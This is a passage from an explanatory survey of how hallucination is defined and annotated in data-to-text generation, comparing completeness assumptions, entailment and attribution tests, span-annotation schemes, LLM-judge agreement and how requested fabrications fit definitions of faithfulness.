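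The distinction therefore needs a mixture of the two. Razniewski and colleagues describe one such mixture, the partial completeness assumption. It assumes that if the database has at least one value for a property, it has all of them, and that if it has none, any value is possible. For Aromi, this gives the usual classifications. "Norwegian" contradicts the record because the record has a value for food, while an invented five-star rating is extrinsic because the record has no value for the customer rating.

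The assumption often holds in practice, but not always. Marie Curie also held Russian and French citizenship, so an evaluator who relied on the assumption would reject a true statement about her as a contradiction. The assumption is safe for properties that can have only one value, such as a person's birthplace. Whether food is such a property depends on the restaurant guide, and its designers could settle this by stating whether a restaurant may have several cuisines.

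Empty fields are harder, because even a field that is meant to have one value can be empty for different reasons. Franconi and Tessaris (2022), in *Relational Algebra and Calculus with SQL Null Values*, set out three meanings that researchers have given to a null, the marker for a missing value. Suppose the "spouse" field is empty in someone's record. The person may have a spouse whose name is unknown, or may be unmarried, or the database may leave open which of these is the case. For Aromi's customer rating, the choice changes the verdict on two simple sentences:

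| What the empty rating means | "Aromi has a five-star rating." | "Nobody has rated Aromi." |
|---|---|---|
| A rating exists, but the record lacks it | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| No rating exists | Intrinsic | Supported |
| Either could be the case | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

Without further information, the last row is the sensible default. The software's behavior isn't a reliable guide to which meaning a null has. Franconi and Tessaris show that nulls in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, don't behave consistently with any of the three meanings. For example, a query for all rows in which each value equals itself leaves out rows with a null, even though a real but unknown value would still equal itself.

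This choice can have a large effect on published error rates. Niu, Wu and colleagues (*RAGTruth*, 2024) had six language models describe 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and customer reviews. The models often treated a null as "no". A model might write that a bar had no Wi-Fi when that field was empty. The researchers counted these statements as hallucinations because the data normally used "False" or "No" for a real negative. They classed the statements as baseless information rather than conflict, which matches the last row of the table.

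Nulls accounted for 17.7% of the hallucinated passages in this task, and for 209 of the 354 from OpenAI's GPT-4. If null had meant "no", GPT-4's total would have been 145, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo's would have dropped from 384 to 315. GPT-4 would then have had fewer than half as many hallucinated passages as GPT-3.5-turbo, instead of slightly fewer. Counting these passages as hallucinations also seems a little harsh, because the models were told not to make anything up but were not given the explanation of null that the models checking the texts later received.

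### Vague words and likely guesses

Entailment is also hard to judge when the wording is vague. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. It probably does in Edinburgh in April but not in Athens in August. Dušek and Kasner's automatic test ran into the same problem with restaurants. It rejected "cheap" for prices under £20, and "adult only" for a restaurant that was not family-friendly. Researchers who work with the E2E data generally accept "adult only", but the rejection is arguably correct, since a restaurant can be a poor choice for children without banning them.

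A literal reading can also find errors where there are none. Taken literally, "wall-to-wall sunshine" isn't supported by weather data, but van Deemter points out that the forecast is still accurate if the day is sunny. A literal reading can miss errors too, because it ignores implicature, which is what a sentence conveys without literally stating it. Suppose a record describes a restaurant as family-friendly at all hours, and a model writes that parents can bring their children at lunchtime. The record entails this, but most readers will conclude that children are not welcome in the evening. Van Deemter wants evaluators to consider both metaphor and implicature when they decide what follows from the data. This is surely right, but it makes the test depend on a reader's judgment as well as on logic.

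Another difficulty is information that is very likely but not certain. An Italian restaurant almost certainly serves pasta, yet the Aromi record doesn't entail it. Van Deemter met this problem in a pilot study of commercial advertisements and leaves open whether such additions are hallucinations. Annotators were told to overlook remarks like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove them false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that this criterion concerns what is true instead of what follows from the data.

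*Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) has a more mechanical rule. Annotators accept anything they can "reasonably" infer from the triples, which means anything that is missing from the triples but appears in the human-written reference text. This makes annotators more consistent, but the rule depends on what one writer happened to add. For example, "wine and cheese" would be a reasonable inference from the record of a French restaurant if the writer had mentioned them.

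Niu and colleagues found a better compromise. They still count unsupported details that may be true as hallucinations, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, but give them an extra label. About 10% of the hallucinated passages in their restaurant task have this label, and researchers with a more tolerant standard can leave them out.

People often disagree about entailment, even when it is the only question they have to answer. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, had five annotators judge whether a reference text entailed each machine-written text. They were split on 29% to 32% of the items. The organizers reviewed 200 of the annotations and could reconstruct a sensible line of reasoning for every one, so carelessness is probably not the main reason for the disagreement.

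### What a reader would accept

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) replace strict entailment with a test based on ordinary speech. A text is attributable to a source if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the statement "According to the source, ..." followed by the text. By this test, "Aromi is affordable" is attributable to the record, but "Aromi is Norwegian" and "Aromi has a five-star rating" are not.

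Annotators first read the text without the source and decide whether they can understand it. "Bradman scored 299" fails at this stage because it doesn't say what he scored in. Hiding the source matters because annotators who can see it tend to fill in the missing context. They then see the source and apply the "according to" test. If the text depends on earlier conversation, they judge what it means in that conversation. For example, "he was 25 years old" may mean that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim, even though the annotator has to do the subtraction.

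The instructions for tables allow this kind of easy reasoning but not guesses about what the data mean. A caption may say that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in Gjilan, a city in Kosovo, because that follows from the population figures in the table. But a caption about an 1825 election in Costa Rica fails because it says that a candidate won 11 "seats" in San José, when nothing in the table identifies the numbers as seats. That may be a good guess, but a reader of the caption couldn't tell that it was a guess.

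The test worked fairly well in practice. Rashkin and colleagues applied it to 200 descriptions of Wikipedia tables from each of five models. Among the texts that annotators could understand, 85% to 89% of the models' were attributable, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. Pairs of annotators agreed on 92% of these judgments. This agreement rate is not directly comparable with the competition's split verdicts, because these annotators were full-time staff trained for the task.

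The test's main advantage over strict entailment is that it fits the way people use language. "Wall-to-wall sunshine" should pass because a listener would accept it as a report of a sunny day, but the remark about children at lunchtime should fail because annotators have to reject texts that are misleadingly worded or lack important context. Evaluators can also require more confidence for a patient's record than for a restaurant guide.

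The test loses most of van Deemter's distinctions. It doesn't separate contradictions (intrinsic hallucinations) from unsupported additions (extrinsic ones). Annotators therefore don't have to decide how many cuisines a restaurant can have, but the result is less useful to someone who wants to fix the errors. The test also ignores omissions, so "Aromi is a restaurant" passes even if the text was supposed to cover the whole record. Nor does it settle how to interpret the empty rating. A reader who takes the blank to mean that no rating exists will accept "According to the record, nobody has rated Aromi", while a more cautious reader will not.

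Neither test checks whether the source is true or what the user asked for. An invented five-star rating for Aromi fails both, even if the user requested it.

Two-way entailment is the better choice for checking short descriptions that must express every fact, mainly because it catches omissions. Attribution seems more practical for long tables and selective reports, but the results depend on who applies it. Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with two of the researchers on 50 examples from question answering and 50 from news summarization. Most disagreements involved vague texts or sources, and in these cases the researchers tended to be strict and the annotators lenient.

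## How annotators decide which mismatches are errors

Annotators need more than a definition of hallucination, so researchers usually also give them guidelines that list the kinds of error to look for and explain how to treat borderline cases, such as a rounded number or a compliment that nobody could verify. These rules strongly affect the results. Suppose a model writes that Aromi is by the river, although this isn't in the record. Some studies would count this as an error whether or not it is true. One would count it only if it is false, and another only if it is true.

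Most of these studies use span annotation, in which an annotator marks the exact words that are wrong and labels each span with an error category. The annotator can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that scores or annotates another model's text.

### Checking basketball reports against the world

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) developed a method for finding errors in long texts and tried it on 21 basketball reports, seven from each of three neural systems, with an average length of 289 words. Three annotators who regularly watched or played basketball read all the reports and marked, categorized and corrected each error.

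The annotators looked for statements that were false about the real game, whatever the system's data contained. Suppose a system writes that the Phoenix Suns will next play away against the Boston Celtics, although its data include nothing about the next game. If the Suns do play in Boston next, Thomson and Reiter don't count this as an error, even though the system was right only by luck. They treat likely inferences the same way. If the data list a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies without a location, a report can place the game in Memphis, which is an error only in the rare case that the teams played elsewhere.

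This method tests factuality, not faithfulness. Thomson and Reiter think it is closer to what users want, though they accept that others disagree. It is also easier for annotators, who can rely on what they know about basketball and look up the rest on sports websites. To check faithfulness, they would have to learn what data each system received, since only some receive data about earlier games. The method works for basketball because the results are public.

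The method has six categories. Most of the examples below come from a demonstration report that Thomson and Reiter assembled from several systems' output:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect number | A wrong figure, in digits or words | A first-half score of 59-42 to the Grizzlies, when the Suns led 52-46 |
| Incorrect named entity | A wrong person, place, organization or day of the week | "Monday" for a game on Wednesday |
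| Incorrect word | Any other wrong word | A "strong" first half for a team that did badly |
| Context error | A phrase that leads readers to a false conclusion because of the text around it | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", after a sentence about the Grizzlies' top scorer, when Thomas played for the Suns |
| Not checkable | A statement that nobody can check, or that would take too long to check | A player's scoring average at that point in the season |
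| Other | A last resort for anything else | |

These categories don't correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. A wrong score that contradicts the data and a wrong opponent for a game that isn't in the data both count as incorrect. Thomson and Reiter wanted categories that annotators would find intuitive, because some had struggled with more linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression".

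The "not checkable" category is harder to justify, because a statement that nobody has checked may be true. It covers claims that would take too long to look up, such as how many points a player had scored by the middle of the season, and claims that can't be verified, such as what the players were worried about. Thomson and Reiter count both kinds as errors because, in their experience, such claims are usually wrong. The claims tended to depend on earlier games, which the systems had no data about.

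This is a reasonable presumption for systems that could only guess. It would be weaker for a current language model, which may have seen the season's statistics in training. The presumption made little difference here, because only 6 of the 418 errors the annotators found were "not checkable". Another 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words, 19 context errors and 3 "other". For the remaining 21, no two annotators chose the same category.

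That is about 20 errors per report. Thomson and Reiter estimate that a sports story needs fewer than one error to be publishable, and that medical reports that support clinical decisions would probably need fewer than one error per thousand reports.

The annotators agreed well on the categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers calculated this after correcting annotations that broke the guidelines. Agreement varied by category, with all three annotators agreeing on 124 of the 184 wrong numbers but only 29 of the 80 wrong words. In the most common disagreement, one annotator hadn't marked anything, usually because they had missed a real error.

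Good annotators were also hard to find. Of the 18 people who attempted the qualifying task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, ten made no effort and four found less than 70% of the known errors. Four passed, but one took no further work, which left three. Annotating each report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

The cheaper, automated alternative was much worse at finding errors. Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version of the program that Wiseman and colleagues had used to extract statements from reports and look them up in the table. It found only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it couldn't detect the other kinds of error. Systems had scored above 90% on this measure, but because it misses so many errors, those scores are a poor guide to how many a reader would find.

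### Four categories for checking against the data

In their 2024 study of open models, Kasner and Dušek used a simpler scheme with four categories, which Song and colleagues adopted in 2026. A fact is "incorrect" if it contradicts the data and "not checkable" if the data neither confirm nor contradict it. "Misleading" covers wording that distorts the data without being strictly false, and "other" covers remaining problems, such as bad grammar, repetition and irrelevant remarks.

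The biggest change from Thomson and Reiter's method is that annotators compare the text with the data instead of the world. "Incorrect" and "not checkable" therefore match the logical definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination quite closely. "Not checkable" also becomes much broader. Thomson and Reiter used it for the few claims that annotators couldn't reasonably look up anywhere, but the newer scheme uses it for any claim missing from the data, including facts that anyone could look up in seconds. If Aromi really is by the river, saying so is not an error in the first scheme but is "not checkable" in the second.

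An example that Song and colleagues give their LLM judges shows how strict the scheme is. The data contain only two facts about Aditi Bhagwat, who is a television actor born on 18 January 1981. The text gives the birth year as 1991 and says that Bhagwat "used to be a popular Indian television actor". It then adds that the data come from a knowledge graph. According to the example, these two sentences contain five errors:

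| Words in the text | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "1991" | Incorrect | The data give 1981 |
| "used to be" | Misleading | It suggests that the actor is no longer alive |
| "popular" | Not checkable | The data don't mention popularity |
| "Indian" | Not checkable | The data don't mention nationality |
| The sentence about the knowledge graph | Other | It is superfluous |

A sentence with the last kind of error could well be true, so treating a total from this scheme as a hallucination rate slightly overestimates hallucination. Song and colleagues seem to reserve "hallucinate" for the "not checkable" category. They report that their best small model hallucinates much less than the same model with prompting alone, with 0.05 "not checkable" errors per text against 0.53. But their best small model makes 1.13 "incorrect" errors per text, more than the three larger models they compare it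 with (0.14 to 0.50). Whether it hallucinates more or less than the larger models therefore depends on whether contradictions count as hallucinations.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) expanded the scheme to six categories by separating incoherent and repetitive text from "other". In its examples, a forecast that mentions 2°C is "contradictory" if the temperature in the data never drops below 4°C. A report that both football teams played aggressively is "not checkable" from match data. A phone description is "misleading" if it implies that the four sensors it names are only some of many, when the data list exactly four.

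### What the guidelines excuse

Song and colleagues told their judges not to count omissions. Kasner and colleagues point out a practical reason for doing this, since span annotation is poorly suited to omissions when the annotator has no words to mark. Song and colleagues had the judges score coverage separately, from 1 to 5. Every fact in the data counted towards this score for descriptions of entities such as the Qin dynasty, but only the important content counted for weather, sports, phones and charts.

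Omissions can still count as errors indirectly. Kasner and colleagues define a misleading fact as one that is technically true but "leaves out important information or otherwise distorts the context". In van Deemter's example of a forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane, an annotator could probably mark "a breezy afternoon" as misleading. But if the forecast covered only the temperature, the annotator might have nothing to mark.

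Both groups also excuse imprecision. Kasner and colleagues accept 11°C where the data have 10.71°C. Song and colleagues accept rounded values, abbreviations, less specific wording and small spelling differences in names. Without such rules, a literal-minded annotator would penalize writers for simplifications that readers want, such as leaving hundredths of a degree out of a forecast.

Opinions are harder to judge. Kasner and colleagues tell annotators to ignore subjective statements, such as calling a phone "lightweight", because these depend heavily on context. Van Deemter's annotators similarly overlooked "amazing atmosphere" in advertisements. But in the example from Song and colleagues, calling an actor "popular" is an error. It isn't obvious why an actor's popularity should need support from the data when a phone's lightness doesn't, especially since the data are more likely to include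 the phone's weight. A stricter rule is probably better for texts whose readers expect the data to support every word, such as medical reports. Most readers of a restaurant guide will recognize "amazing atmosphere" as promotional language.

The guidelines also differ on what to do when an annotator is unsure. Thomson and Reiter's annotators could look things up, and marked a claim as "not checkable" if that would take too long. Kasner and colleagues tell annotators to skip anything they aren't sure about, and any fact they would want to check with Google or ChatGPT. A doubtful claim is therefore more likely to count as an error in Thomson and Reiter's study.

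After annotators agree that a sentence is wrong, they have to decide how many errors it contains. Thomson and Reiter give the example "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds", for a game in which Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers, or one wrong name, because another player, Solomon Hill, had 30 points and 6 rebounds. Thomson and Reiter prefer the reading with the fewest errors, which here is the wrong name. But if a report gives a score of 30-20 and both numbers are wrong, they count two errors. Kasner and colleagues ask annotators to mark the longest continuous stretch, so that one mark covers a whole fact. For repetitive or badly written passages, Song and colleagues ask them to mark only a few representative words and count each passage as one error.

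No rule of this kind works for some sentences. One system wrote that a player's performance gave the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a record of 118-0 in a playoff series, although the game wasn't a playoff game. In pilot tests, annotators struggled to mark specific errors in this sentence. Thomson and Reiter considered a separate category for nonsense but decided it would be too hard to define.

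Kasner and colleagues measured how much such instructions matter by having two models annotate 84 texts, first with the full guidelines and then with only the list of categories. Without the guidelines, Llama 3.3 marked 3.4 errors per text instead of 2.4, and DeepSeek-R1 marked 1.6 instead of 1.0. Most of the extra marks were not real errors, since both models' annotations also agreed less with the researchers' own. The texts, data and categories were the same each time, so removing the borderline rules alone raised the error count by 40% to 60%.

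### Conflict and baseless information

Niu and colleagues took a different approach in RAGTruth, their collection of nearly 18,000 annotated texts. About a third of these are descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues. Each model received structured data on matters such as parking, reservations, Wi-Fi and music, along with up to three customer reviews, and had to write an objective overview of 100 to 200 words. Annotators marked hallucinated passages as either conflict or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. The examples below are from the restaurant task:

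| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict** | The data say that the restaurant takes no reservations, and the text says that it does | A reviewer had trouble finding a table because the place is always crowded, and the text says that it is in a crowded area |
| **Baseless information** | The data mention takeout, and the text adds delivery | A reviewer praises the happy hour, and the text adds that it runs daily from 4 to 7 pm |

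Conflict is roughly intrinsic hallucination, and baseless information is roughly extrinsic. The second distinction is meant to separate plain errors from subtle ones, which require more interpretation. This works well for conflicts. For example, an annotator has to read the review carefully to see that "crowded" described the restaurant and not the neighborhood. The distinction is less clear for baseless information. Niu and colleagues define the subtle kind as inferred details, insights or sentiments, but exact opening times for a happy hour look more like plain invention.

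Niu and colleagues have a decent argument for counting unsupported details as hallucinations even when they may be true. Models often get detailed facts wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, so people who supply a model with sources usually tell it not to go beyond them. Someone who would rather not count either these details or misreadings of empty fields could use the extra labels to remove up to 27% of the 9,290 hallucinated passages in the restaurant task.

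By the strict standard, 68.6% of the restaurant descriptions contained at least one hallucination, compared with about 30% of the news summaries and about 30% of the answers to questions. The researchers attributed part of the difference to models' inconsistent handling of structured data, especially times and attributes. The rate for restaurant descriptions ranged from 26% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to 95% for one version of Meta's Llama 2. All of the models date from 2023, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

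The RAGTruth annotations are still in use. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses them to test a method for detecting hallucinations. It scores the method on whole answers, which makes it easy to compare with other methods but ignores most of the detail the annotators recorded. A description that only misreads an empty field counts the same as one that invents the entire menu.

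### How far people and LLM judges agree

Annotators agree fairly well on whether a text contains an error, but less well on where it is and what kind it is. In RAGTruth, two annotators labeled each text independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on the individual passages.

Kasner and colleagues studied this in more detail, with LLM judges as well as people. They downloaded new data about weather, phones and football matches, so that no judge would have seen it before, and had four models write texts about it. Crowdworkers annotated 1,200 of these texts. Of the 230 crowdworkers who took a qualifying test, only 50 matched the researchers' own annotations well enough to pass. Six language models annotated the same texts, following the same guidelines.

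The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, which here is 1 if two annotators mark exactly the same words with the same categories and 0 if their marks never match. The judges' scores against the crowdworkers ranged from 0.18 for Llama 3.3 to 0.33 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Ignoring the categories raised o3-mini's score to 0.46, so a good part of the disagreement was over the type of error. These scores are low, but the best judges roughly matched the agreement between two crowdworkers, and the researchers averaged only 0.44 on 12 texts that they all annotated.

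Low agreement doesn't show who is right, so the researchers also examined individual annotations. They considered 52 of the LLM judges' annotations and 49 of the crowdworkers' fully correct, out of 108 each. Another 13 of the judges' annotations and 17 of the crowdworkers' identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category. The judges' sample contained equal numbers from all six categories, so rare and difficult categories counted as much as common ones, and the judges' overall accuracy may have been better than these figures suggest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did best. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was fully correct in 12 of 18 cases, compared with 5 for GPT-4o.

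In many of their mistakes, the judges failed to apply the guidelines. For example, they marked rounded numbers as misleading and treated subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as factual errors. In others, they misread the data, such as by claiming that it contained no wind speeds when it did.

The study makes a good case for replacing crowdworkers with LLM judges, at least for this task. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini. But the case is good partly because the crowdworkers weren't very accurate, and it doesn't show that either group's error counts are reliable. The LLM judges were models from early 2025 or before, so today's models would presumably do better.

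Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two judges' error counts, averaged for each system, had a correlation of 0.955 (where 1 is a perfect match), so the judges ranked the systems almost identically. The correlation was lower for individual texts, at 0.666, and only 0.256 for "not checkable" errors in individual texts.

The difference is clearest in the weather forecasts. On the same 48 forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as "not checkable" and 7 as "misleading", whereas Gemini marked 1 as "not checkable" and 57 as "misleading". A researcher counting extrinsic hallucinations in these forecasts would get 20 from GPT-5.1 and 1 from Gemini.

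People also had trouble with these categories. Three of the researchers annotated 240 texts by four systems. They agreed closely on each system's average number of errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but no better than chance on its average number of "misleading" errors (alpha was slightly below zero). For "not checkable" errors, alpha was 0.50.

GPT-5.1's error counts for the four systems also correlated well with the researchers' own, at 0.73 to 0.94 depending on the type of data. These correlations are encouraging but limited evidence, because each is based on only four systems and the researchers had used GPT-5.1's annotations to choose which texts to check.

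### Recent error rates and why they are hard to compare

Song and colleagues' results are among the most recent for ordinary data-to-text tasks. The table below gives the average number of errors per text, counting all four kinds, as judged by GPT-5.1 on 100 inputs for each type of data. "Trained" means the researchers further trained the model on the WebNLG collection.

| Model | Entity descriptions | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
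|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |

Errors are now rare in some of these tasks. After training, the larger Qwen model made about one error per 50 hockey summaries. Weather forecasts are still difficult, probably because the model has to summarize hundreds of values at once. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the best current systems presumably make fewer errors.

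There has probably been real progress since Kasner and Dušek found in 2024 that more than 80% of texts by open models had an error, but these figures can't be compared directly with that result. The 2024 figure is the share of texts with at least one error, while the newer ones are errors per text. A rate of 0.76 errors per forecast could mean that 76% of the forecasts have one error each, or that a few have many and the rest have none.

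The choice between these measures can reverse the ranking of two models. In RAGTruth's restaurant task, GPT-4 had fewer hallucinated passages than GPT-3.5-turbo (354 against 384), but more of its texts contained at least one (290 against 272). It also had more hallucinated passages per hundred words, because its texts were shorter.

A different rule can lead to much lower rates. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDR-Bench, a benchmark in which a model explores a large database without a specific question and reports what it finds. The databases contain hospital records, wearable-device data and companies' annual financial reports. The researchers checked 1,850 findings from ten models for hallucinations. Average rates ranged from 0.61% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.69% for Qwen3-Next, with GPT-5.2 at 0.95% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 4.08%.

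But these rates include only statements that are true and that the model couldn't have inferred from what it had seen. Liu, Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether models were scoring well by remembering facts from their training instead of analyzing the data, and false statements don't help answer that. In a typical case, a model correctly attributed a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that wasn't in the data. In another, a query returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model filled in the rest from the diagnosis and common drug combinations. The researchers note that this could be dangerous in practice even when the guess is right.

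The low rates in DDR-Bench exclude outright misreadings of the data, so they don't show that models rarely get the data wrong. In a separate analysis of failures, the same researchers found models that mistook a downward trend for an upward one. This would count as an error in most of the other studies, and Ji and colleagues would call it an intrinsic hallucination.

The next table applies five of these schemes to four sentences about Aromi. It assumes that Aromi really is by the river, serves only Italian food, and has become expensive since someone entered its prices as "low". "Probably" marks cases the published guidelines don't settle.

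| Scheme | "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant." | "Aromi is by the river." | "Aromi is expensive." | "Aromi has an amazing atmosphere." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | Incorrect word | Not an error | Not an error | Probably not checkable |
| Niu and colleagues | Conflict | Baseless, with a label for possible truth | Conflict | Probably baseless |
| Kasner and colleagues | Contradictory | Not checkable | Contradictory | Not an error |
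| Song and colleagues | Incorrect | Not checkable | Incorrect | Probably not checkable |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Not counted | Hallucination | Hallucination | Probably not counted |

A model that wrote only the two middle sentences would score perfectly under Thomson and Reiter's rules and as badly as possible under DDR-Bench's. If it wrote only "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant", the scores would be reversed.

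Error rates from different annotators aren't necessarily comparable, even when the annotators follow the same rules. Crowdworkers found at least one error in 71% of the 1,200 texts that Kasner and colleagues used. With the same guidelines, DeepSeek-R1 found errors in 56% and GPT-4o in 95%. A company could therefore advertise a low error rate by choosing a lenient judge. Comparisons are much safer within a single study, where the same judge applies the same rules to every system.

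## Why a request to fabricate conflicts with faithfulness

All of these annotation schemes assume that the model is supposed to get the data right, or at least the facts. But sometimes a user wants the opposite. A teacher may want a match report with planted mistakes for students to find, and a dishonest restaurant owner may want a rating that no customer gave. For such requests, the usual definitions of hallucination lead to an awkward conclusion:

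1. Text that the source does not support is a hallucination.
2. A request to fabricate asks for text that the source does not support.
3. A good answer gives the user what they asked for.

Therefore, a good answer to a request to fabricate is a hallucination, and an answer without hallucinations disobeys the user.

This argument is reconstructed from common assumptions in the field and isn't any one researcher's view. The quickest reply is to accept its conclusion but deny that hallucinations are always bad. Maynez and colleagues accept hallucinations in summaries if they are true and helpful, so perhaps evaluators should also accept the ones that users request. "Hallucination" would then describe only how a text relates to its source.

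But most people read a hallucination rate as an error rate, so a model that did what users asked would look worse than one that ignored them. The reply also doesn't help with mixed cases. Suppose a user asks a model to change only the food in the Aromi record to Norwegian, and the model writes "Aromi is an expensive Norwegian restaurant". "Norwegian" is a requested falsehood and "expensive" is a mistake, but both contradict the record. An evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to look for a flaw in the premises.

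### Is the instruction part of the source?

If the source includes the user's instruction, then a user who asks for a description of Aromi as a Norwegian restaurant has supplied some support for "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant". This reading has some basis, since a language model receives the data and the instruction as one piece of text. In ordinary data-to-text generation, it rarely matters whether the instruction counts as part of the source, because an instruction like "describe this restaurant" contains no claims about what the restaurant serves.

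Some taxonomies treat the instruction and the source material separately. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the instruction as the task and its constraints, such as subject, format and length, and the input context as the material the model has to work from. It calls a departure from the instruction an "instruction inconsistency" and a departure from the material an "input context inconsistency", and classifies both as types of faithfulness hallucination.

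Here is how the scheme applies to two possible answers when the user asks for a description of Aromi as a Norwegian restaurant:

| Answer | Compared with the instruction | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant." | Consistent | Contradiction with input content |
| "Aromi is an Italian restaurant." | Task requirement inconsistency | Consistent |

Whichever sentence the model writes, it hallucinates. Read literally, the scheme makes the puzzle worse, because now even the faithful answer is a hallucination.

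The scheme is more lenient about additions than contradictions. Unsupported content counts as "baseless information" only in tasks that require strict adherence to the material. Xu and colleagues exempt additions, but not contradictions, in tasks that seek new information. If a user asks for an invented rating, the model can therefore supply one without hallucinating in this sense.

A separate part of the scheme compares text with the real world. Its category for made-up claims about real things excludes "artistic or creative fiction", so a fake rating for a real restaurant would fall under it in an advertisement but not in a novel. The category for contradicting established facts has no stated exception for fiction, so its wording would still cover a novel that described the real Aromi as Norwegian. This omission looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice.

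Xu and colleagues use the type of task to decide which errors are possible. In their scheme, data-to-text generation should reflect the input without adding, omitting or altering anything, while story writing should expand on it. A request for an invented review based on the Aromi record has elements of both, so an evaluator would have to consider what this particular user wanted as well as the type of task.

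Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, offer some evidence that checking a text against an instruction and checking it against a source are different skills. They take five types of hallucination from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* and ask a separate yes-or-no question about each, because one response can contain several types. A text can therefore be judged consistent with its context but not with its instructions, or the reverse.

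They mainly tested decision models, which choose among fixed verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing an answer. One of these, jev, had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on the context question but only 61.8% on the instruction question. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on texts with the error and on texts without it, so guessing would give 50%. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol scored 82.7% and 78.9% on the same questions. Each question had its own dataset, so differences between the texts may explain part of the gap. Still, a judge that is good at finding conflicts with the data may be poor at detecting that a model has not followed the user's instructions.

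Liu and colleagues, who proposed the unified definition of hallucination, treat a failure to follow instructions as a different kind of error from hallucination. This seems right, because a model that writes five sentences when the user wanted four hasn't necessarily written anything false.

Merging the instruction with the source would also create a logical problem. If a restaurant can have only one cuisine, adding "Aromi is Norwegian" to the Aromi record makes the source contradict itself, so it entails every statement. Van Deemter describes a similar problem with treating everything that influences a language model's answer as its input. That input tends to be inconsistent, so evaluators would need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail every statement.

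The other problem is that many requests don't specify the falsehood. "Invent a customer rating for Aromi" permits five stars or two but entails neither, so the invented rating is unsupported even if the instruction is treated as part of the source. To deal with both problems, an evaluator needs a way to let the instruction override parts of the record and leave other facts open.

### Choosing a world to check against

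Liu and colleagues' definition allows for both. They define hallucination as a mismatch with a reference world model, which represents whatever counts as true for the task. This reference can be a document, a database, a game or the real world. Formally, it consists of a set of possible world states, a set of possible histories (including the user's instructions) and rules for which combinations of the two are allowed.

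The evaluator must also specify a view function, which selects the part of that world relevant to the input, and a conflict policy for when sources disagree. Together, these choices determine a function T(x, c), which labels each claim c in an output y for an input x as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

The table below shows the results for a user who wants a Norwegian Aromi, under two conflict policies:

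| Claim about Aromi | The record overrides the instruction | The instruction overrides the record |
|---|---|---|
| It is Norwegian. | False | True |
| It is Italian. | True | False |
| It is expensive. | False | False |
| It has a five-star rating. | Unknown | Unknown |

Under the second policy, a falsehood counts as a hallucination unless it was requested, which is the distinction the evaluator of "an expensive Norwegian restaurant" needed.

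As the last row shows, only false claims count, so this definition unfortunately leaves out most of what other researchers call extrinsic hallucination. An evaluator can include it by adding a rule that the source is complete, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about summarizing a news article. Anything missing from the source would then count as false, as it does under the closed-world assumption.

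The definition doesn't require the chosen world to be real. Liu and colleagues give a chess position as one example. They also mention the question of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled, which has better and worse answers. An evaluator can presumably check a text against a world with a Norwegian Aromi in the same way.

Instructions can't always change what counts as true. In one example, a user gets a button's name wrong and tells a model to click "Submit" on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The model tries to click "Submit" anyway, and Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination under a policy that "instructions cannot override reality".

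In a less clear example, a user states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model answers "Freedstadt". Liu and colleagues classify this answer as false because their policy for this case gives the document priority over the user's words. They classify the model's further claim that Freedonia has two million people as unknown.

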